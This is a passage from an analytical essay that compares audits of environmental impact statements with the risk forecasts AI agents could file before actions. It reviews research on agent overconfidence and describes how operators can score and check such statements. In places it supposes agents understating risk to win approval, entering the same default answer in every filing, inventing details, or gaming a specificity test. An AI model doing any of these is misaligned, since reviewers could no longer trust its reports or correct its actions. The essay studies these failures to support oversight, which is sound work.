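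These audits all suggest that assessors are fairly good at listing the kinds of effect a project will have, but much less reliable at predicting their size. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from EIANZ, the professional body for Australia and New Zealand, summarises the research in the same way: assessors rarely miss an effect altogether, but they often overestimate or underestimate its size.

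### Why a vague forecast cannot fail

A forecast that a quarry will cause "some increase in dust at nearby homes" would be correct whether dust rose by 1% or tripled. A forecast that dust at the nearest house will stay below a stated concentration on every working day is more useful to the neighbours, but it is riskier to make, because a single windy afternoon could prove it wrong if there is a monitor at the house.

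A simple accuracy rate favours vague forecasts. If one consultant makes ten precise forecasts and gets seven right, while another makes ten that are too vague to be contradicted, an auditor who counts successes will score the first at 70% and the second at 100%. The American auditor's separate category for vague successes is useful because, without it, the share of accurate forecasts would have looked almost twice as high.

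EIANZ notes that authors tend to leave out how uncertain their predictions are, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. A vague statement such as "No significant effect is expected" serves both aims, because it expresses no doubt and includes no measurement that could prove it wrong.

Forecasts of direction have a milder version of the same weakness. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* checked whether effects had moved in the direction expected by two health impact assessments from Scotland and Wales. It did not test whether the assessments had the scale or severity right, and its authors had worked on them. A guess at direction alone will often be right by luck. The paper also describes a problem that affects precise forecasts too, which is that governments took measures to soften the expected harm. When a warning leads someone to prevent the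 damage, a useful forecast looks wrong.

An agent that must give a probability can't just predict "some increase", but it can still be vague about the event. In the storage example, each volume had a 2% chance of being "in use". To check that figure, the operator needs an unambiguous test, such as whether anyone asks for data from the volume within 90 days. A longer period would catch more of the rarely used archives, so the forecast should change with the period.

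### Which forecasts get checked

The British audit covered only projects with planning permission, and this alone can distort its results. Suppose that 100 projects would each cause 10 units of damage. Half of the statements forecast 6 units and half forecast 14, so the forecasts are correct on average. If the authorities refuse every project with a forecast above 10, the 50 that go ahead all have forecasts of 6. An auditor will find that every one of those forecasts was 4 units too low, even though nobody deliberately lowered a forecast.

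The same thing will happen to an operator who checks only the actions that a reviewer approved. The operator can partly avoid this because a rejected software action can still provide information, unlike a dam that was never built. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete a volume, for example, the operator can watch whether anyone opens it.

Monitoring adds a second distortion, because people mostly measure what they expected to change. If a statement predicts noise, someone may install a noise meter, but a decline in an insect that no one mentioned is likely to go unnoticed. The count of six unpredicted effects in 28 projects is therefore a minimum. An execution log is less selective, since it can record every file an agent changed, expected or not. But the log won't show that a colleague in another department later made a bad decision because a file was missing.

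Counting correct forecasts also gives trivial ones the same weight as vital ones. The studies behind the Deepwater Horizon well may have been right about many routine matters, so an audit of this kind could have rated them highly, even though their mistaken assumption about the size of a spill mattered more than all the routine forecasts together.

More recent audits from British Columbia show that missing data can instead exaggerate failure. They test the economic benefits that mining companies forecast in their assessments, not environmental harm. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) covers 27 mines that the province had approved and that should have opened by 2022. It compares forecast with actual production, jobs and tax, but had enough data for only 55 of the 81 possible comparisons.

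On average, the mines with usable data produced 77% less than forecast. That average includes 13 mines that never opened, each counted as a 100% shortfall. The 11 working mines with enough data fell short by about half. The reported 100% shortfall in tax comes from the 13 unopened mines and one working mine, which paid 7% of the forecast amount. Unopened mines are easy to audit because their output is zero, but companies rarely publish the number of jobs at working mines.

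The audit also records zero for each year a mine is late and ignores anything it produces after its forecast closing date. This is a fair way to test forecasts for particular years, but a mine that opened five years late and then met all its targets would still score badly. The job figures are based on even less data. Four working mines had enough to assess, and their results ranged from none of the forecast jobs to 11% more than forecast.

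An earlier and smaller audit, *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), examined three coal mines that had all operated, so unopened mines do not affect its results. The mines delivered 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast tax. The province's mining association called the information "outdated" and disputed the picture it gave, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. All three mines are among the 27 in the larger audit, so the two audits are not independent. Even so, working mines fell well short of their forecasts in both, and the errors mostly favoured approval. The figures alone cannot show whether the companies were over-optimistic or overstated the benefits on purpose. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025)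 found no government agency that systematically verifies how much of the promised benefit arrives.

### Can agents predict their own success?

An agent can attach a number to every forecast with almost no effort, and software can often record the outcome, so two of the main problems in environmental audits are easier to solve. But the numbers may still be inaccurate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested their accuracy on 100 programming tasks with three models: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks were substantial, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files.

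For each task, one agent wrote the code and a second agent, using the same model, estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read files but could not run or change anything. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress at three points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code, and in a separate version of the test it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

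| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Almost every average estimate is too high. The exception is Claude's late estimate of 17%, which is below its true rate. Its confidence fell on the tasks it was completing as well as on those it was failing, so the low estimate was not a sign of insight. Large errors were also more common when the code failed. Of the forecasts for code that failed, 62% had put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of those for code that worked had put it below 30%.

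The forecasts were also only slightly better than chance at separating the tasks a model completed from those it failed. Had they ranked the tasks well, an operator could have corrected for overconfidence by lowering every forecast. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The three models scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, when they could see the finished code. Surprisingly, the extra information did not raise any model's score, though with only 100 tasks the differences between the two sets could be due to chance.

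Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent that forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a technical setting that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The agent that reviewed the finished code thought the logic seemed sound and gave an 82% chance, but the code failed. A fluent explanation is not a reliable guide either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating a long rationale as evidence of a good forecast.

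Asking for bugs reduced the overconfidence of all three models, at a little over twice the cost per review. However, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the code failed (12 points) or worked (11 points), so the operator could have got the same benefit by subtracting a constant. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two models had found some real faults, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

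Agreement among models was weak evidence that a prediction was correct. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they had to look for bugs in finished code, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. An operator who required three models to approve an action would feel much safer than these figures justify.

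The evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own code an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's code higher, at 91% to 72% for its own. GPT had the higher success rate in the main experiment, so both gaps may partly reflect better code. Each model was also overconfident about the other's code, so using a reviewer from another company would not have solved the overconfidence problem.

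Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, saw overconfidence in longer tasks. They gave an agent based on GPT-5 five machine-learning research problems, with three attempts at each, and it beat the existing methods in 1 of 15 runs. They list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring faults, though they did not ask it for probabilities. In a related run, the agent sent more than 55 messages monitoring a stalled training job as if it were working normally. An agent that misjudged the current state of its work in this way would get its forecast wrong however well it reasoned about risk.

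Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, whose success rates would be higher. That would narrow the gap between forecast and result even if the forecasts stayed the same, so a smaller gap would not show that the newer models are better at distinguishing their likely failures from their likely successes.

### Forecasting side effects

The larger limitation of these studies for impact statements is that they concern success at the task. An agent told to delete 40 storage volumes may be 99% sure that it can delete them, and be right, but destroy the finance team's archive by doing so. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding how closely to check each step an agent takes, likewise treats the chance of an error separately from its consequences.

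The closest research on side effects comes from software maintenance. A programming agent usually works on one part of a system and runs only that part's tests. Those tests can all pass even when the change breaks another program that relied on the old version. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to list the components a change would break before anyone made it. They then ran the whole system to see which ones broke.

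An untrained agent, built on a small model with 3 billion parameters, named 44% of the affected components in artificial test systems and 28% in real software libraries. Su and colleagues then trained the model on the recorded results of other changes they had made in systems they could reset. The shares rose to 59% and 50%, so the trained agent still missed half of the affected components in real libraries. In the American and British audits of impact statements, auditors found few effects that nobody had listed, but they had no way to rerun events and count everything that changed.

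A map of known dependencies predicted better than the trained model when the relevant link was on the map, and worse when it was not. Some errors will remain with any model, because two systems that look identical on the map can react differently to the same change. In some tests, checking every component worked better than relying on the forecasts, as long as each check was quick. This supports requiring an agent to make quick checks before it forecasts.

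Accuracy also matters more for some decisions than for others. Su and colleagues show that protecting a component is worthwhile when the probability of breaking it exceeds the cost of protection divided by the cost of the damage. In the storage example, copying all 40 volumes costs $200, or $5 each, and losing a live volume costs $5,000. If a copy would prevent the loss, it is worth making whenever the chance that the volume is live exceeds 0.1%. The operator should therefore make copies whether the true figure is 2% or 10%, and mistaking one for the other would not change the decision. But if the agent forecasts 0.05% when the true figure is 2%, the operator would skip a worthwhile precaution.

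Some effects need no forecast because the maker of a tool can declare them. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a set of office tools and labeled each one by whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Training taught small models to ask before taking irreversible actions with familiar tools, but they asked much less often with tools they had not seen before.

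Larger models also have trouble judging the effects of their actions. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 experiment in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where the result of the first attempt was still pending or the same request had arrived twice. If the action were a payment, the agent could pay twice. They also cite a survey of 98,291 published tools, which found that labels were common but too coarse to show what a particular call would do.

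In one test of newer models, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) examined how well 17 leading models, without special training, could predict how a given set of training data would change a model's behaviour. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, much like those in the programming study, while a forecasting system trained for the purpose reached 0.80. Some AI systems do far better at predicting public events, and the survey of forecasting agents mentions one that matched a benchmark set by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But a great deal of information is published about elections and prices, whereas perhaps only one person in the finance team knows whether anyone still needs volume 17.

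Rare failures are harder to study, and the results so far are uneven. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training models to make their rare failures easier to forecast, using a game in which a model might leak a password. Forecasts improved about 60-fold for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.4-fold in the first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model. A harder version of the game produced gains at every model size, but they varied widely between training runs.

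None of these experiments had a leading model estimate the probability of specific harms before each of thousands of ordinary actions while someone else recorded what happened. An operator therefore can't assume that agents forecast side effects better than they forecast success, and has to collect that evidence from its own agents.

### How to score a forecast of rare harm

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An operator can measure how good a set of forecasts is with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome.

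Suppose an agent states a 2% chance of harm for each of 100 similar actions, and harm follows in 10. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if harm happened and 0 if it did not. Each of the 90 harmless actions adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the total, and each of the 10 harmful ones adds 0.98², or 0.9604. The mean is 0.096. An honest forecast of 10% would have added 0.01 for each harmless action and 0.81 for each harmful one, for a mean of 0.090.

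The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecast of 2% scores 0.02 for each harmless action and 3.91 for each harmful one, for a mean of 0.41. A forecast of 10% scores 0.11 and 2.30, for a mean of 0.33.

| Stated chance of harm | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
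|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | Infinite |
| 2% | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| 10% (the true rate) | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 18% | 0.096 | 0.35 |

The agent in this example understated the risk fivefold, yet its Brier score is only 7% worse than an honest forecast's, while its logarithmic score is 26% worse. The Brier score also penalizes forecasts of 2% and 18% equally, since both are 8 points from the true risk of 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, the extra penalty for 2% is more than three times that for 18%, which suits a regime concerned mainly with harm that nobody was warned about.

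Under either rule, a forecaster whose only goal is a good score does best by reporting its true estimate. But an agent may also gain from approval, and a Brier penalty of 0.006 would do little to deter it from understating the risk. Under the logarithmic rule, a single harm after a forecast of 0% makes the average score infinite. An operator can avoid this by setting a minimum forecast of, say, 0.1%, but one unlucky event at that minimum would still add 6.9 to the total.

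Neither score includes the cost of the harm, so the operator should also compare the declared loss with the actual loss. Managers can understand this comparison without knowing about logarithms. If each harm costs $5,000, the agent declared an expected loss of $10,000 over the 100 actions but caused $50,000 in losses.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If each action independently had a 2% chance of causing harm, 10 or more harms would occur in about one of every 29,000 such batches. Four or more would occur about 14% of the time, so an operator who saw four harms should wait for more data before blaming the agent. Neither figure would hold if the harms had a common cause.

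Good calibration is not sufficient either. An agent that forecasts a 10% chance of harm for every action in the example is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the reviewer choose which actions to stop. Suppose another agent forecasts 50% for 20 of the actions and almost zero for the other 80, and all 10 harms fall among the 20. Its Brier score is about 0.05, and a reviewer can prevent all the harm by reading only those 20 statements.

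The models in the programming study fail this comparison badly. Using each model's true success rate as the forecast for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own forecasts before the work scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34, and their forecasts after looking for bugs were still worse than the success-rate forecasts, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. An operator with a record of past results would have made more accurate forecasts by using each model's average success rate instead of the model's own estimates.

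Agents' judgements may still be useful once corrected. In *Alignment Forecasting*, GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals as the specially trained system and ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.801. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.206 against 0.134, because its probabilities were further from the real frequencies. An operator can correct that kind of error by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes and adjusting later forecasts.

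The correction requires data on enough outcomes. It takes around 10,000 similar actions to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 2,000, and even then the expected numbers of harms are only one and five. No regulator will ever see that many similar dams, but a large company's agents may take 10,000 actions in a day, though few of them will be alike.

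## Copied and empty statements

An operator can score a forecast only if it is about the action at hand. Environmental statements contain much boilerplate, text so general or so often copied that a reader learns nothing from it about the particular project. Some reuse is harmless, such as copying a description of the climate and coastline for a second project in the same bay. Reuse is a problem when the copied text is false for the new project or would be true of any project.

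Copying costs less than doing a new assessment, so price competition encourages it. A Chinese assessor writing for the online magazine Sixth Tone recalled that an assessment form, the short document required for a smaller project, used to cost 20,000 to 30,000 yuan ($2,800 to $4,200). After a rule change in 2018, the number of assessment agencies grew eightfold and the price fell to 10,000 yuan. Enviliance's *China reveals violation cases of illegally falsified EIA reports* reports that in 2021 a chemical company in Nanjing paid only 4,000 yuan for the assessment of a wastewater project, a case the environment ministry later published as an example of falsification. That fee leaves little money for site visits or measurements.

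General text also feels safe. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, observes that US agencies often write excessively long statements, sometimes thousands of pages, to avoid lawsuits, although courts have held that clarity and sound analysis matter more than volume. Authors have an obvious reason to reuse wording that has survived a lawsuit, and wording too vague to be wrong can't be held against them later. They also have little reason to check pages they expect nobody to read.

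### A port report reused for Shenzhen Bay

In March 2020 the transport bureau of Shenzhen, in southern China, published an assessment of a 110 million yuan (about $16 million) plan to dredge a shipping channel in Shenzhen Bay, and invited comments. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reported that the city's Shipping Channels Centre had commissioned the assessment from the South China Sea Institute of Oceanology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Readers noticed that some sections were identical to an earlier report on a channel at Zhanjiang, a port about 500 km away, and the name "Zhanjiang" still appeared repeatedly in the text.

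The institute apologised on 29 March. It had used the Zhanjiang report as a template and described the Shenzhen document as an unfinished version that it should not have posted, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Report of SZ Bay project exposes loophole* (2020). The transport bureau ordered a new assessment. Xie, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, wrote that it would cover effects on mangroves and migratory birds. If the first report neglected these effects, the template did more damage than the stray place name suggests, because it also determined which effects the institute studied.

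By early June the city's environmental authorities had fined three organisations, including the institute and the transport bureau, a total of 6.2 million yuan ($880,000) for falsifying the assessment, according to Sixth Tone's *To Work, China's 'Eco-Redlines' Need to Be More Than Just Red Tape*. The fines were just under 6% of the project's budget.

Members of the public caught the copying because the writers had forgotten to change a name. A search-and-replace would have removed the clue and left the borrowed analysis in place. Dialogue Earth also argues that the row over plagiarism distracted people from the equally important question of whether China's "ecological redlines", the boundaries of specially protected areas, were binding on such a project.

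### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

BP revised its spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico in June 2009, ten months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A spill plan sets out how a company would respond to an accident. It is not an impact statement, but it also needed federal approval. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) is 582 pages long and opens with a "quick guide" whose page numbers run to 116.

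After the explosion, people outside the government read BP's spill response plan closely. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that BP had listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals under "sensitive biological resources", though none of them lives anywhere near the Gulf. BP had also named a professor who died in 2005 as a wildlife expert, and had given wrong telephone numbers for several other experts. Walruses are Arctic animals, so the list probably came from a plan for a colder sea.

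Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, noted that the government had approved the plan despite these errors. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, PEER added that BP had included no information on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, and it took the mistakes as a sign that no regulator had seriously read the plan. That is probably true of the prose, but agency staff did compare the worst-case flow in BP's exploration plan for the well with its spill plan. Reviewers who are short of time tend to check the entries they can compare with something else and leave the rest unread.

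### 1,600 filings from one engineer

In about four months from late September 2020, a Chinese agency with a single registered assessor produced 64 full reports and 1,576 of the shorter forms, for projects in 25 provinces and regions. That is about 13 documents a day with no days off. An environmental watchdog group drew attention to the total in February 2021, and the government began reviewing hundreds of the documents, according to Caixin's *Fraud Suspicions Swirl After Engineer Files 1,600 Environmental Impact Reports* (2021).

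Caixin's *Perverse Incentives Plague Environmental Impact Reporting in China* (2021) reported that the total was twice that of the next most productive engineer in the country. The second engineer must therefore have put their name to around 800 documents in the same period, or six to seven a day, which is about as hard to believe.

Caixin traces the problem to the 2018 change in the law, which created a shortage of licensed engineers and led some companies to rent out their qualifications. A licensed assessor had to compile each report, but full-time colleagues could help. According to Sixth Tone's contributor, assessors began collecting fees for signing reports that other people had written. The consultancy China Policy reports that in 2024 China's environment minister described a "high-yield" assessor, exposed in 2021, whose company had forged some 48 reports and 879 forms. This is probably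 the same case, which would mean that officials judged a little over half of the filings to be forgeries.

Somebody discovered the fraud by counting signatures across reports, since it could not have been detected in any single one. An operator can likewise count how many agent statements each of its reviewers approves. If one employee has approved 500 in a day, her approvals mean very little, however sensible each one looks.

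Cases as blatant as these are not typical. The environment ministry checked 335 reports that provincial authorities had approved between April and September 2019 and found misconduct in 15 (4.5%), all of which had passed an official review (Hou, 2020, *Accuracy, quality essential in environmental reports*). The ministry may have missed careful copying, which is harder to detect than a wrong city.

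### Whether page limits reduce padding

In the Council on Environmental Quality's 2019 figures, the average final US statement was 669 pages long and the median was 445. Only 7% had 150 pages or fewer, and 25% had 300 or fewer. These counts leave out the appendices, which averaged another 1,037 pages. The two averages add up to 1,706 pages, so the White House economists' figure of about 1,700 pages a statement almost certainly includes appendices.

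The Council's 2020 update covered 656 statements and found almost no change in length. Drafts averaged 575 pages, 11 fewer than before. According to an accompanying fact sheet, the appendices totaled 584 pages in the average draft and 1,042 in the average final statement, an increase of 78%. In the 2019 figures, the main text grew by only 14% between the draft and the final version. Agencies' replies to public comments may explain part of the difference, but the figures still show that new material tends to go into the appendices.

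The page limits that Congress set in 2023 exempt appendices. Zapatka and Landau compared energy-related statements from before and after the limits, counting 500 words of main text as one page. Their totals are lower than the Council's partly because this measure is stricter than the Council's count of physical pages.

| Main text of energy-related impact statements | Before the 2023 limits | After |
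|---|---|---|
| Average length | 317 pages | 269 pages |
| Median length | 260 pages | 212 pages |
| Within 150 pages | | 32% |
| 151 to 300 pages | | 33% |
| Over 300 pages | | 35% |

The average fell by 15%, but more than a third of the later statements exceeded even the higher limit for extraordinarily complex projects. Environmental assessments hardly changed, probably because most were already short enough. Zapatka and Landau call the evidence early because a full test needs more reviews that began after the limits took effect. They did not measure appendices or judge quality, so agencies may have cut padding or useful analysis, or moved some of either into appendices.

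An operator that limits the length of an agent's statement should count attachments toward the limit. Otherwise the agent can give the reviewer a short summary and leave an important warning in an attached file.

### The broader impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers have already tried a similar rule on themselves. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers whose work was theoretical or very general could write that the section did not apply. As with environmental impact statements, the people seeking approval wrote the forecast of harm. The comparison with AI agents is weaker in one respect, because the distant effects of research are much harder to predict than the effects of deleting a file.

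Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, identified themes in a sample of 300 of these statements. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects. They differed in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they expressed and whether they presented the consequences as good or bad. Some also recommended ways to limit the harm.

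In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) gathered the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers at the conference. They examined how far researchers engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits, and compared the results by subject, country and type of employer. They concluded that a requirement to write statements needs the right incentives, clear guidance on what a good statement contains, and open discussion of the results. Neither study tested whether the predicted consequences came about, so the evidence doesn't show how well researchers forecast them.

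In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question, which asked whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. Researchers could answer yes, no or not applicable, and later versions asked for a short justification. Congress had done the opposite in NEPA, where it replaced a signed finding with a detailed statement. The checklist makes an omission easy to spot, but a researcher can tick "yes" after writing one empty sentence.

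The conference's later guidance includes a useful rule against boilerplate, which is that researchers should mention a harm if there is a direct path to it from their work. For example, a paper that improves image generation should discuss deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not, even though somebody could use the method to build a deepfake generator faster. A warning that fits almost every paper gives readers no reason to treat any one paper differently, and the same is true of "data loss is possible" when an agent adds it to every filing.

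### When a language model is the author

A 300-page statement at 500 words a page has 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a model could write it for $2. An official who reads 250 words a minute would need ten hours to finish it. Length was always a poor measure of care, but now a long report no longer shows even that somebody spent time on it.

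Reviewers should also expect different errors when a model writes the statement. A model told to adapt the Zhanjiang report would probably have replaced every "Zhanjiang" with "Shenzhen" and edited the surrounding text to fit. It might also have invented a local bird survey. The result would be harder to recognise as a copy and could contain false details that the original did not.

US agencies are already building such tools. Saren describes PolicyAI, a federally funded system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) whose models learn recurring structures, legal references and language templates from past impact statements. One of its tools flags legally significant wording from statements that courts have upheld or struck down. This should make documents more consistent, but also makes it easier to reuse text that was legally safe before. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership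 Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports that the laboratory has since worked with OpenAI to test coding agents on drafting tasks.

The Interior Department plans to use more AI in its decisions while keeping a "human in the loop", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. The firm warns its clients that AI-written material may contain errors and that opponents of a project may use an agency's reliance on AI against it.

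In *Principles for use of AI in IA*, written for the International Association for Impact Assessment, Bingham, Bond and colleagues (2025) hold humans fully responsible for anything AI contributes, from the first decision to use it through the final monitoring. They say anyone who uses an AI tool should disclose its name, the date and what they used it for. Experts should also verify the output independently and look for hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements presented as information.

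Bingham and colleagues also want to keep AI-written assessments out of the data that developers use to train generative models, because training on such output can make later models less accurate. Excluding them would be difficult for any tool that learns from an archive of past statements. Once agencies file AI-drafted statements there, the tool will learn from its own stock phrases unless somebody has labelled those statements.

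Bond and Dusík (2025), who both helped write these principles, point out in *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment* that the principles are voluntary. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 20 specialists, most of whom were conference speakers on AI, had also helped write the principles, or worked for development banks or UN agencies. The group is too small and has too much of a stake in the subject to show what ordinary assessors think, but its members know the tools.

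The respondents expected assessors to change from "originators" to "checkers" of text, at least for routine passages. They also feared that junior staff who never draft a report would not learn enough to judge one. Bond and Dusík add that models without specialised training can produce text that is too generic and often miss local matters such as old grievances, informal authority and seasonal change. These facts distinguish one site from another, and they seldom appear in the documents a model has read. An agent about to delete a company's files has the same difficulty if somebody knows who needs them but has not written it down.

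Some respondents worried that authorities might hand the review to AI as well, which they regarded as an extreme scenario for environmental projects. With thousands of agent actions a day, AI would normally review all but the most serious statements.

Evidence of errors in AI-drafted environmental reviews is still mostly anecdotal. Lauren Schramm, a consultant, told US environmental professionals in May 2026 that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations and content that was not specific to the site (Schramm 2026, *Beyond the hype*). She names no agency or project and gives no count, so we cannot tell how common these errors are. She also warns that complete sentences do not make a complete analysis. Her slides include a sample paragraph on wetlands, with several statements that wetlands are important and a promise that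 mitigation will make the impacts "less impactful".

Other government documents are clearer cases. South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI 17 days after publishing it because it cited research that AI had made up. According to Rest of World, the minister responsible thought that most likely nobody had checked the citations. In the United States, a court ruled against the health department over calls for grant applications that cited fake studies and misrepresented real ones, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

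The two faults in the American case need different checks. Software can check in a second or two whether a cited study exists. But someone has to read the study, or trust a model to read it, to find out whether it supports the claim.

Models make impact statements easy to write, but they may partly make up for this by making the statements easier to check. Schramm notes that newer models can search a whole administrative record for contradictions between sections and unsupported conclusions. A model asked which animals in BP's plan do not live in the Gulf would very likely have found the walruses. Lack of time to read the document is therefore no longer an excuse. But a model can check a statement only against the information it has access to, so a consistent account of the wrong storage volumes would pass.

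### Free text and typed fields

US agencies use different headings for the same subject. Zapatka and Landau found that the Bureau of Land Management discusses a project's effect on the view under "Visual Resources", the Department of Energy under "Aesthetics" and the Forest Service under "Scenic Resources". A researcher comparing them has to know all the names. An operator can avoid this from the start by giving its agents typed fields that each accept only a certain kind of entry, such as a number, a date or an identifier from an existing list.

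The example of the 40 storage volumes shows the difference:

| Free text | Typed entry | What software can check | How the entry becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unused storage will be removed" | Identifiers of volumes 1 to 40 | Each volume exists and no machine is using it | The agent lists every volume it has access to |
| "Impact should be minimal" | 2% chance of loss for each volume, $5,000 per loss | How often losses follow | The agent enters 2% for every job |
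| "Relevant teams may be affected" | Owners' names from the company's register | The names match the register | The agent always names the same team |
| "Changes can be rolled back if needed" | Restore command, cost and deadline | The command works on a test copy | The agent enters "reversible" by default |

All the phrases in the first column would fit thousands of other jobs, and software can do little with them. Software can test the typed entries, but the last column shows that a form can become as rote as an essay. Forms are quicker to read than reports but also quicker to fake, and 96% of the 1,640 Chinese filings were forms.

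Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are irreversible, and writes "low risk, reversible" in every impact statement. Its entries on reversibility are 98% accurate, but they miss all 20 of the actions that a reviewer most needs to see. The operator could notice the problem without knowing which entries are wrong, because the entry never changes.

Some remedies are simple. The form should have no default answers, so the agent must at least make a choice. Software should fill in any field it can determine itself, and the agent should have to attach evidence for the rest, such as the access records behind its 2%. If a field has had the same value in 99% of filings for a month, the operator should find out why, and perhaps stop asking the agent for it.

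Typed fields also leave things out. The most useful warning in the storage example, about data that someone reads only once a year, was a sentence in the uncertainty field that no drop-down list would have contained. A short free-text field, limited to perhaps 100 words, is therefore worth keeping for whatever the other fields cannot express.

### A test for empty text

An operator can check whether that free text means anything by testing whether a reader can tell which action it describes. For example, the operator could pick 20 statements about similar actions, such as 20 deletions, and use software to remove the fields that identify each action, along with all names, identifiers, dates and amounts. A reader would then try to match the stripped statements to a separate list of the 20 actions.

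Someone who matches 20 statements to 20 actions at random will get one right on average. The chance of getting four or more right by luck is about 2%. Four correct matches would therefore suggest that at least some statements are specific, and 15 would show that most are. If the reader gets only one or two right, the agent could probably have swapped the statements without anyone noticing. The Shenzhen report would have done badly on this test, because without the place names its copied sections fitted Zhanjiang at least as well.

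A reader can easily distinguish a deletion from a payment, so a batch that mixes different kinds of action would make weak statements look good. If the 20 actions are nearly identical, the statements should be alike, and a low score means the agent should have filed one statement for the whole batch.

A statement can score high and still be false. An agent could invent a finance archive, describe it in detail and have its statement matched every time, so the operator still has to check the details against the company's records. An agent that learned about the test could also pass it by paraphrasing the action in every field. To guard against that, the operator can ask the reader to note which words led to each match, and discount any match based only on a description of the action.

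## Forecasts shaded to win approval

An agent's statement can identify the right storage volumes in the right format and still understate the risk. This has three common causes. The forecaster may make an honest error because the data are poor, though such errors should overstate the risk about as often as they understate it. Optimism makes most forecasts too low without any intent to mislead. In strategic underestimation, the forecaster deliberately gives a lower figure than they expect in order to gain approval.

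The remedy for an inaccurate forecast depends on the cause of the error. Better data reduce honest errors, and adding a fixed percentage to forecasts can offset optimism, but a forecaster who wants approval can compensate by starting from a lower figure. Outcomes alone rarely show whether the cause was optimism or deceit, since both produce low forecasts. Much of the research on this question concerns the cost of roads, bridges and railways.

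### The argument from 258 transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when governments or investors decided to build. The projects were in 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998, and cost about $90 billion in total. Adjusted for inflation, costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects.

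| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Adjusting for inflation makes a difference. According to *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), an earlier study by Merewitz put the average overrun at a little over 50%, but that study did not correct for rising prices.

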